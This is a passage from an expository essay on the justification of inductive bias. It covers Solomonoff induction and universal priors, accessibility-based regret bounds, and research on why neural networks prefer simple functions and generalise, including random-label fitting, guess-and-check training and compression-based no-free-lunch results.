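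Sterkenburg concludes that this does not escape Putnam's argument. Anyone using the method must stop the approximation at some point to make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, the method cannot be used in practice.

### Languages that make any function simple

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but its supporters answer that the invariance theorem limits how much. If one language can run programs written in another through an interpreter of *c* bits, then every string's complexity in the first language is at most *c* bits greater than in the second. This constant matters less as the string gets longer.

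But for a fixed amount of data, the constant can be as large as we like. We can put the 256 oatmeal functions in any order and define a language in which the program 0 prints the first function, 10 prints the second, 110 the third, and so on, up to 255 ones followed by a zero for the last. In this language, 300 ones followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The new language can therefore compute everything the ordinary one can, but it ranks the 256 functions by simplicity in the order we chose. If we put D ("tasty if hot or bright but not both") first, D is the simplest function of all.

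Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a lemma that has the same effect on predictions. Mixing any universal prior with any computable predictor produces another universal prior, however little weight the original keeps.

This is enough to make a universal prior favor grue. Suppose a sequence records emeralds, with 1 for green and 0 for blue. A mixture puts 99.9% of its weight on a predictor that assigns probability 1 to the first 1,000 emeralds being green and all later ones blue, and the remaining 0.1% on an ordinary universal prior. After 1,000 green emeralds, the mixture gives at least a 99.9% probability that the next one will be blue.

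If that emerald turns out green, the odd predictor is ruled out and predictions then follow the ordinary prior. The mixture bound limits the extra loss from the whole episode to 10 bits. A single prior can favour a switch to blue after 1,000 emeralds, or at a few other points, but it cannot give a high probability to a switch at every point, because its weights add up to at most 1. Even so, the mixture bound does not protect someone who cares about one particular prediction.

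A bad prior can permanently harm an agent that chooses its actions. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that uses a universal prior to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed a "dogmatic" universal prior under which any departure from a given routine very probably ends all future reward. As long as AIXI expects more than a small reward from the routine, it never departs from it and so never finds out that this belief is false.

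Requiring the chosen language to have a short interpreter in some reference language might rule out such languages as unnatural, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. Goodman raised the same problem for words with "grue" and "bleen".

The word "simple" can also become meaningless. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for any prior there is a code that describes an object of probability *p* in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so more probable objects have shorter descriptions. Every prior therefore amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language.

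### Dominance without simplicity

Sterkenburg asks what simplicity contributes even if we settle on a language. The mixture bound requires only that every rival have some positive weight. For each rival, the mixture then gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it, a property called dominance. The proof that Solomonoff induction eventually learns every computable sequence also relies on dominance, and does not require shorter programs to have larger weights.

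The universal priors do not have to be defined by program length. Sterkenburg had proved earlier that the same family of priors results if the programs' bits come from a biased coin or from many other random processes. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a string of ten ones has a probability of about 35% and a string of two zeros 1%, so a longer program can count for much more than a shorter one.

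Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many programs and their weights cannot add up to more than 1. Every program beyond some length must therefore have a tiny weight. But that length can be a thousand bits or a trillion, so this argument gives a scientist no reason to prefer the simpler of two theories.

Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction is useful as an ideal for real learners to approximate. For any computable method, one can choose a language and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation. And no computable approximation can learn all computable sequences, the ability that made the ideal attractive.

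He distinguishes two defenses of the method. The first is that it is reliable, meaning it will learn whatever pattern the world contains. This assumes that the world is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, did not share statisticians' computational limits. The second defense is that the method is optimal, meaning it does about as well as any method people could actually use. This requires no assumption about the world, only about the available methods.

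### Accessibility

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland took the second route in September 2026. They accept that no language is simplest in an absolute sense. They also accept that success on earlier problems cannot justify a bias, and prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for that case. Following Schurz, they propose to prefer accessible predictors, meaning those that someone could easily reach from what they already have.

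They measure how inaccessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that leads to it. The full text of *Hamlet* is one way to specify the play, and a compressed file is a shorter one. A command that downloads the play is shorter still, but works only on a computer with an internet connection. For a reader who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

A learner's "information vantage point" is everything it can already draw on. For an AI program on a computer, this might include the files on the disk, installed software and the internet. A large trained model is accessible if a short command downloads it, even though its code is enormous. Tomorrow's stock prices are not accessible, because no short command retrieves them.

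Having a lot of text is not enough. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book would have to be about as long as the book, so the library makes nothing more accessible.

In the mathematical version, a universal computer can read a string *q* that contains all the background information. The relative universal prior, *M*_*q*(*x*), is the probability that a program written by coin tosses prints *x* when it has access to *q*. We no longer have to choose between programming languages, because *q* can contain interpreters for all of them.

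### A bound on regret by information

Their main theorem, theorem 3, compares this predictor with any rival program *p*. Let *K*_*q*(*x*) = log₂(1/*M*_*q*(*x*)), which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the data *x* for someone who has *q*. Define the information that *p* adds about *x* as

*I*_*q*(*p* : *x*) = *K*_*q*(*x*) − *K*_*p,q*(*x*),

the number of bits saved by having *p* as well as *q*. The theorem is that, for every *x*,

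loss of *M*_*q* − loss of *p* ≤ *I*_*q*(*p* : *x*) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the universal computer, and not on the rival, the background or the data.

By the definition of log loss, the regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the rival's probability for *x* to *M*_*q*(*x*). A universal prior with access to the rival's code includes a program that runs that code, so up to a constant factor it gives *x* at least as much probability as the rival does. Giving that prior access to *q* as well can lower the probability by at most another constant factor, since a program can ignore *q*. The regret is therefore at most the logarithm of *M*_*p,q*(*x*)/*M*_*q*(*x*) plus a constant, and this logarithm is *I*_*q*(*p* : *x*).

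The table compares the new bound with the older one, which depends on the length of the rival's code and ignores background information. All figures leave out constants.

| Rival predictor | Older bound on regret | New bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| a billion-bit program that a 200-bit command can download | a billion bits | 200 bits |
| a short program with a million random bits of its own | a million bits | close to zero, barring luck |
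| a program that contains the next 1,000 results, which look like coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

Only the last rival can win by a wide margin, and it can do so only because it contains the answers.

Another theorem in the paper limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. Suppose a design procedure of *r* bits, which may use *q* and random numbers, writes the rival's code. The expected information that the code adds about *x* is then at most *r* bits plus a constant. The proof also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by *s* bits is at most 2^−*s*. For example, guessing 20 coin tosses correctly would be worth 20 bits, but someone guessing at random has only about a one in a million chance of doing so.

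If human designers are physical systems that a computer could simulate, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, the limit applies to them too. They cannot expect to invent a predictor that does much better than *M*_*q* from the same starting information.

### What the bound justifies

Like the guarantees of learning theory, the theorem only guarantees performance relative to a class of rival predictors. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure *M*_*q* will predict accurately. If every accessible predictor fails tomorrow, *M*_*q* may fail too. The improvement is that nobody has to pick the class by hand. For example, the mixture includes both the straight lines and the contrived cubics of the modulo-19 problem, with a penalty that depends on how long they take to specify.

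This gives us a reason to use the best methods we have, but it doesn't answer Hume, who asked why we should expect any of them to work. It is also consistent with Wolpert's theorems, because the bound holds for every sequence, including the overwhelming majority on which no predictor can do better than answering 50% each time.

The choice of language still matters, though less than before. The constant depends on the universal computer, and a perverse choice of computer could make it enormous. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on a computer that keeps the constants small. That is reasonable when there are millions of data points. But for the eater with two untried bowls, answering 50% for each gives a total loss of only 2 bits, so if the constant is even 2 bits, the bound can't guarantee a smaller loss than that.

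Predictions also depend on whether past observations count as background or as part of the sequence. Suppose a million zeros are stored in *q* and a new sequence begins. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the probability *M*_*q* gives to a 1 as the first new bit stays above some fixed positive number, however many zeros *q* contains. If the zeros are instead the beginning of the same sequence, the probability of a 1 next tends to zero as the zeros accumulate. In the first case, the predictor still gives weight to alternatives with no record on the new sequence, including one that always predicts 1. In the second, that alternative has already been wrong a million times. Background information alone therefore does not produce the confidence people have in long-standing regularities. That confidence requires treating the past and the future as a single sequence, which is close to the assumption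 Hume questioned.

The theorem is also limited to log loss, whereas Wolpert's main result concerns zero-one loss. Under zero-one loss, a predictor must pick an answer and cannot hedge with a probability of 50%. Putnam's recipe, applied to *M*_*q*, produces a sequence on which *M*_*q* guesses wrong every time. Either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of that sequence right, although neither adds appreciable information about it. The regret against one of these trivial predictors can therefore grow without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, since constructing it requires the incomputable *M*_*q*. They suspect that a modified bound holds for other losses but have not proved one.

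Finally, *M*_*q* is as incomputable as Solomonoff's original prior. One can approximate it by running all programs in parallel, giving shorter programs more computing time. Matching a fast 100-bit program this way could take about 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) times as long as running the program itself, so a practical learner has to search far more selectively. Sterkenburg observes that any argument for one approximation over another looks much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

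## Which functions neural networks prefer (2017 to 2025)

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed activation function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce errors on the training examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. An experiment first reported in late 2016 made it much harder to explain where a neural network's inductive bias comes from.

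### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the networks with the same settings. The table gives their results without regularisation (measures meant to stop a network from fitting its data too closely).

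| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

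With random labels, no learner can expect to beat the 10% accuracy of guessing on new images. Surprisingly, the networks fitted the random training labels almost perfectly, and took only slightly longer than with the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

There are 10^50,000 ways to label CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If a network could produce only a small share of these labellings, it would almost certainly have failed to fit a random one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels on *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

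This makes the usual guarantees of learning theory useless here. After training on random labels, Inception had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%. A bound that covers every function the network can produce, whatever the labels, must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the correct labels.

Regularisation does not explain the networks' generalisation either. Adding two common forms raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks could evidently memorise the random labels and still learn something from the true ones.

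### A preference with almost no restriction

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that picks uniformly at random among all functions that fit the training images would mislabel 90% of new ones. Inception mislabelled 14%. It can represent almost any labelling of the images, so its lower error has to come from a preference among the functions that fit. Testing on held-out images cannot supply this preference, because the no-free-lunch theorems apply to cross-validation too.

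The preference could come from the training procedure, which may reach some functions in the class more easily than others. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a procedure that only reaches part of a class effectively shrinks the class. The preference could also come from the network itself, because many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others.

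### From parameters to functions

A network small enough to count by hand shows how this works. Suppose we ignore smell, so the inputs are whether a bowl is hot and whether it is bright, each written as 1 or 0. Two hidden units each receive both inputs, and an output unit receives their outputs. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the nine parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 settings but only 16 possible functions, all of which the network can produce.

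The eater has found that cold dull bowls are bad, while hot dull and cold bright ones are tasty. The only untried kind is hot and bright. Both function A ("tasty if hot or bright") and function D ("tasty if hot or bright but not both") fit these results. Someone who picks between them at random predicts "tasty" half the time. But 281 settings of the network produce A and only 10 produce D, so someone who picks at random among these 291 settings predicts "tasty" 97% of the time.

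More parameter settings produce A than D because A leaves more of the network unused. One hidden unit can compute A and the output unit can copy its output, so the other hidden unit's three parameters can take any of their 27 combinations. D needs both hidden units, and each must play a specific role.

The preference still depends on how we describe the bowls. If the inputs are "mixed" (hot or bright but not both) and "bright", the same three results leave 281 settings for A and 273 for D, and the preference almost disappears.

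Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this effect in larger networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the parameters the function that the network computes. A distribution over parameters therefore gives a prior over functions, which can be very uneven even if the distribution over parameters is flat.

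They used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven inputs give 128 possible cases, and so 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible yes-or-no functions. They checked that the network could produce almost all of these functions. Without training the network, they sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in a billion billion, but some turned up very often. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the *r*-th most common function a probability of 1/(*r* ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1.1% for the most common function. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

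The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and estimated its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when a string consists of repeated patterns. They used this as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The probabilities stayed below a bound of the form

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of the function and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. This resembles the universal prior. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

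The bound comes from a general argument about maps that have a short description and send many inputs to the same output. The argument shows that any strong bias in such a map must favour simple outputs, but the evidence that networks are biased comes from the sampling. For a larger network, the researchers could sample only its labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, by a rougher measure.

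To apply these results to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent picks almost uniformly among the parameter settings that fit the data. Their experiments on random parameters could not test this assumption.

### Prior and likelihood

The argument had another gap. Networks seemed to prefer simple functions and to generalise well, but it was hard to change the preference and see whether generalisation changed with it. Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

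They used the same seven-input problems and a ten-layer network with tanh activation functions, which are smooth S-shaped curves. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its width. When the curve is wide, a tanh network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and random networks produce complicated functions more often. With ReLU units, the width has almost no effect on the preference for simple functions.

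The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit such a training set. On simple targets, networks with a starting width of 1 generalised much better than those with a starting width of 8. The advantage shrank as the targets got more complicated, and both did poorly on very complicated targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target.

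Mingard and colleagues point out that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, all three learners perform equally well on average over all targets. A preference for simple functions therefore lowers accuracy on complicated ones, but complicated functions are so numerous that the average drop is almost impossible to see in an experiment. Suppose a learner makes no errors on a million simple targets, where chance would give 50%. Its average accuracy on the remaining 3 × 10³⁸ targets then has to be only about 10⁻³³ below chance to balance this gain.

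To explain the results, Mingard and colleagues separated the part that depends on the network from the part that depends on the data. Bayes's rule gives

P(*f* | *S*) = P(*S* | *f*) × P(*f*) / P(*S*),

where *S* is the training set. The prior, P(*f*), is the probability that random parameters produce *f*. The likelihood, P(*S* | *f*), is 1 if *f* fits every training example and 0 if it does not. P(*S*) is the probability that random parameters fit the whole training set. For a given training set, then, the network's preference among the functions that fit is exactly its prior preference.

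The data determine how quickly wrong functions are ruled out. A function with error ε fits all *m* independently drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits all 10 of 10 examples with probability 35%, but all 64 of 64 with probability 0.1%.

The strength of the prior matters because there are many more complicated functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^−*K*, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern at a starting width of 1.

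If the preference were slightly weaker, with the probability of each function proportional to 2^(−0.9*K*), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. At a starting width of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet random networks nearly always produced complicated functions.

The researchers then used the prior and an approximate likelihood to predict how complicated the functions found by training would be. The predictions matched the main features of the results from 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training set sizes. The researchers also cite a 2021 comparison across many data sets and architectures, in which gradient descent produced each function with roughly the same probability as random sampling. This supports the assumption made in 2018, at least as an approximation.

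The evidence was weaker for larger problems. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution again led to more complicated random functions and worse generalisation. But the researchers could not calculate the likelihood for problems of this size, so they relied on the similarity to the small ones. The width of the distribution affects both which functions random sampling produces and where gradient descent begins, so changing it does not fully separate the network's own preference from one that training adds.

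The tanh results also show that networks do not all prefer simplicity to the same degree. The activation function determines how easily the preference can change. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024) examined how rapidly the outputs of random networks vary, without requiring the networks to fit a training set. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) report in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that the study found a bias towards simple functions by several measures.

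### Training by guessing

If most of the preference comes from the parameter-function map, a network should generalise even without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method they called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the parameters at random until the network labels every training example correctly.

The experiments used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The network had to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training examples. It was flexible enough to fit those examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Nevertheless, the networks found by guessing had about the same test accuracy as those trained by gradient descent.

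In this comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar training losses, as they explain in their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Two networks can both label every training example correctly, but the one that does so by a larger margin has a lower loss. At a given loss, guessing and gradient descent found similarly good networks. Without grouping by loss, gradient descent would have done much better, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses.

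The training sets were also tiny. If each guess had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion guesses, and each further example would double the number. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods that improve a network gradually. These generalised about as well as gradient descent, but they don't sample networks at random, so they don't directly test the claim that good networks outnumber bad ones.

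### A proof for random networks

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises if a small enough network could have produced the labels. They call this small network the teacher and the larger one that learns the student. Let *p* be the probability that random parameters make the student compute exactly the same function as the teacher. If the number of examples is greater than

(ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

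then with probability at least 1 − δ, the student found by guess and check has a true error below ε. (The theorem requires *p* < 1/2 and δ < 1/5.)

We can see why by listing all the random guesses before seeing any data. The learner goes down the list and returns the first function that fits the data. The teacher's function always fits, and it appears about once in every 1/*p* guesses, so the learner rarely has to check many more than 1/*p* guesses. In effect, it chooses from a finite class of about 1/*p* functions fixed in advance, so the usual bound for finite classes applies.

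In the small oatmeal network, *p* is 281/19,683 if the target is A and 10/19,683 if it is D. The first term in the formula, ln(1/*p*), is therefore 4.2 for A and 7.6 for D. Guess and check prefers A, so it has a better guarantee for A than for D.

For larger networks, Buzaglo and colleagues found a lower bound on *p* by counting the parameters that do not matter. Suppose each weight can take one of *Q* values, including zero, and the network has one hidden layer and no added constants. The student copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and the rest have an outgoing weight of zero, whatever their incoming weights. With *d* inputs, *s* hidden units in the student and *t* in the teacher, this fixes only *dt* + *s* of the student's *ds* + *s* weights, so *p* is at least *Q*^−(*dt* + *s*).

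If the student has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the teacher has 5 hidden units, and each weight can take 16 values, the student has 101,000 weights. Only 1,500 of them need particular values for the student to match the teacher, so about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound based on the number of functions the student can produce would require about 2.8 million examples.

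The theorem is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it assumes something about the target. If no small network can produce the labels, *p* may be so small that the guarantee requires more examples than there are inputs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would hold for ResNet18, a standard network with an error of about 30% on ImageNet, if a teacher with an eighth of the width and about 241,000 parameters could produce the labels. They could not verify that such a teacher exists, and even if it does, finding it by training might be impractical.

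Their main result also assumes that labels contain no errors and that each weight can take only a limited number of values. When weights can vary continuously, a random weight has probability zero of being exactly zero, so counting exact copies no longer works. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) removed both assumptions for deep ReLU networks by counting approximate copies, whose weights can all vary slightly without changing the output much.

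Suppose a network *w* units wide and *d* layers deep can approximate the target, and the learner uses a larger network, *W* wide and *D* deep, choosing uniformly at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Madhow and Wang proved that with *n* examples the error is at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of inputs and outputs. If the target network is 5 wide and 3 deep and the learner's network is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, *wdWD* is 150,000, while the learner's network has about nine million parameters.

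The guarantee for corrupted labels is much weaker. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that share multiplied by the width of the larger network, however many examples there are. If that network is 100 units wide, the bound guarantees nothing once about 1% of the labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' networks were much wider and degraded only gradually as more labels were corrupted, so the theorem does not yet explain their experiment.

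### Architecture and optimiser

The results on random search show that gradient descent is not always necessary for generalisation. But Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that it is necessary in some cases.

They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. A table of ratings might have one row for each eater and one column for each bowl. If every rating is the eater's appetite multiplied by the bowl's quality, the table has rank 1, and a few of its entries can determine the rest. A table of low rank is a sum of a few such tables. The learner receives some measurements of a table and must reconstruct it as a product of matrices. The size of the matrices corresponds to the network's width, and their number to its depth.

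Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights often reconstructs such tables well. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check does worse as the factorisation gets wider, until it does no better than choosing the parameters without looking at the data. This holds for a family of activation functions that includes tanh and the case with no activation function.

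The product of two matrices with no activation function between them shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, so in a very wide factorisation the entries behave like independent random numbers. The measured entries then carry no information about the unmeasured ones, just as in the uniform average of the no-free-lunch theorems.

Depth has the opposite effect. With no activation function and suitably scaled random weights, guess and check improves as the factorisation gets deeper, until it reconstructs the table perfectly. In experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested, while the results for guess and check matched the two theorems.

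The evidence from ordinary networks is also mixed. Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks did better under guess and check. According to Alexander and colleagues, Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in that experiment. In Peleg and Hein's own experiment, gradient descent generalised better than guessing, and greater width helped gradient descent but not guessing. Greater depth made both methods worse, but Peleg and Hein were cautious about this result because it contradicts much other work.

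These findings are consistent with the proofs for random networks, whose upper limits on the error loosen as the student gets wider. A wide network can therefore have a useful preference under random sampling and a better one under gradient descent.

Architecture also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Inception and the plain network with three hidden layers had similar numbers of parameters, were trained by gradient descent, and fitted the true training labels perfectly, but their test accuracies differed by 33 points. Inception applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them.

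Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. They think the simplicity preference of random networks largely answers the first question. They expect the optimiser to matter more for the second, particularly by helping networks learn useful features of the data, and they suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases of this kind. Their experiments support the claim about simplicity best for small problems with yes-or-no inputs, where they could measure both the prior and the outcome of training.

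## The claim that real data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity (2023 to 2025)

A preference for simple functions helps a learner only if its targets are simple too. Mingard and colleagues could check both the preference and the targets on small yes-or-no problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) claim that the two match in machine learning generally. They argue that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs them) and that neural networks favour outputs of low complexity. If so, one learner can do well on many kinds of problem, and they conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build models. They first circulated the work in 2023 and published it as a position paper at the ICML conference in 2024.

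### Compressing the labels of a dataset

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, and the sender must transmit their labels. With ten equally common classes, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, or about 166,000 bits in all. The sender can instead transmit a trained network that assigns a probability to every possible label, followed by the information the receiver needs to correct the network's predictions. Standard coding methods use about log₂(1/*q*) bits for a label the network gave probability *q*, so a confident and correct prediction takes almost no additional bits.

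This puts an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. Let *K*(*Y*|*X*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels *Y* when given the inputs *X*. For *n* examples and a network *p*,

*K*(*Y*|*X*)/*n* ≤ *L* + (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + *c*)/*n*,

where *L* is the network's average log loss in bits, *K*(*p*) is the complexity of the network and *c* is a small constant. The term with the logarithm pays for marking where the description of the network ends.

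The limit is hard to use because the network's size counts toward the message. A million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as many as the labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used a method that trains a network along only a few hundred to a few thousand random directions in the space of its parameters, then rounds the results. The code for the network and the decoder took another 2.5 kilobytes, or about 20,000 bits. If the rounded numbers took 30,000 bits and the average loss was half a bit per label, the whole message would take about 75,000 bits, less than half the labels' 166,000.

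They compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and most of the tables they took from OpenML, a public repository, in this way. They first made all classes in each table equally common, because labels are easy to compress when some classes are much more common than others, even if the model learns nothing from the inputs.

The inputs are compressible too. The general-purpose program bzip2 compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but to 837 megabytes when the researchers shuffled the data first. Much of the saving on the reviews therefore came from the order of the data rather than from a wasteful file format. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes unshuffled and 9.69 gigabytes shuffled.

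Nobody in the dispute of the 1990s thought that real labels were coin tosses, so rejecting that hypothesis does little to settle the dispute. But the label compressions also show that the departure from uniformity is large, because only about one random labelling in 2^*s* can be compressed by *s* bits. The departure is towards labellings that a small network can produce. The evidence covers only datasets that people had thought worth collecting, usually because they expected the inputs to predict the labels, as Webb had pointed out. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world datasets are like.

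### A theorem about incompressible labels

The same inequality gives a new no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose someone draws *n* labels at random from *C* equally likely classes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* has an average log loss on those labels of at least

log₂ *C* − (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + log₂(1/δ) + *c*)/*n* bits.

Encoding each label takes log₂ *C* bits if all *C* classes get the same probability, so the fraction limits how much any classifier can improve on blind guessing.

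The proof counts programs. As with strings of coin tosses, there are too few short programs to describe most of the *C*^*n* possible labellings, so nearly all labellings have a complexity close to *n* log₂ *C*, the length of a plain list of the labels. A classifier and its corrections together describe the labels, so their combined length cannot be less than the labelling's complexity. For nearly all labellings, a short classifier therefore needs long corrections, which means its loss is high.

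For example, if a classifier takes 100,000 bits to describe, its average loss on a million random yes-or-no labels is at least about 0.9 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for blind guessing. With ten million labels, the minimum rises to 0.99.

Wolpert's theorem is about inputs the learner has not seen, whereas this one is about the labels used to fit the classifier. It holds even if the classifier is chosen after seeing those labels. It is also consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks fitted random CIFAR-10 labels almost perfectly. A perfect fit to those labels requires a network that takes about 166,000 bits to describe, and networks with more than a million parameters have room for that.

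### Networks outside their own domain

The fact that labels are compressible doesn't show whether networks designed for one purpose have a bias that suits another. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image in which every pixel held one feature. They then trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for photographs, to predict the labels. Such a network looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but here the features were arranged arbitrarily.

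The networks still predicted well. The researchers also calculated a guarantee from the weighted bound for finite classes, giving a network that compresses to *K* bits a weight of about 2^−*K*. At 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a margin of 5.9 percentage points after a million examples. On the tables, the guaranteed error was close to the error measured on test data, so the networks' compressibility was enough to explain most of their success.

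This is good evidence that simple functions fit many unrelated tables. It is weaker evidence that networks tend toward such functions without being constrained to, because training along a few hundred or a few thousand directions forces the result to be compressible. It also does not show that specialised learners are unnecessary. Goldblum and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 study by Grinsztajn and colleagues on why methods based on decision trees still outperform deep learning on tables.

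Language models also transfer between kinds of data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

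These percentages don't count the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test file was only one gigabyte, so the inequality above gives no useful limit on the complexity of the photographs or the speech. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) likewise notes that very large models compress worse once their own size is counted. It also notes that the small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, with at most 3.2 million parameters, did significantly worse on images and audio. The architecture alone therefore does not explain the transfer, which must depend partly on scale or on what the model learned from its text.

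### GPT-3 and short formulas

Goldblum and colleagues needed sequences of known complexity to measure a language model's preference for simplicity directly. They built formulas from the number 2, the position *i* in the sequence, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. A sequence's complexity is the number of operations in the shortest formula that produces it. For example, the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on has a complexity of 2 because its shortest formula, (2 + *i*) × *i*, uses two operations. This language is much weaker than a real programming language, which made it possible for the researchers to list every formula with up to seven operations.

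They then measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave to the first 30 digits of each sequence. On average, the probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, roughly as it would under Solomonoff's universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did.

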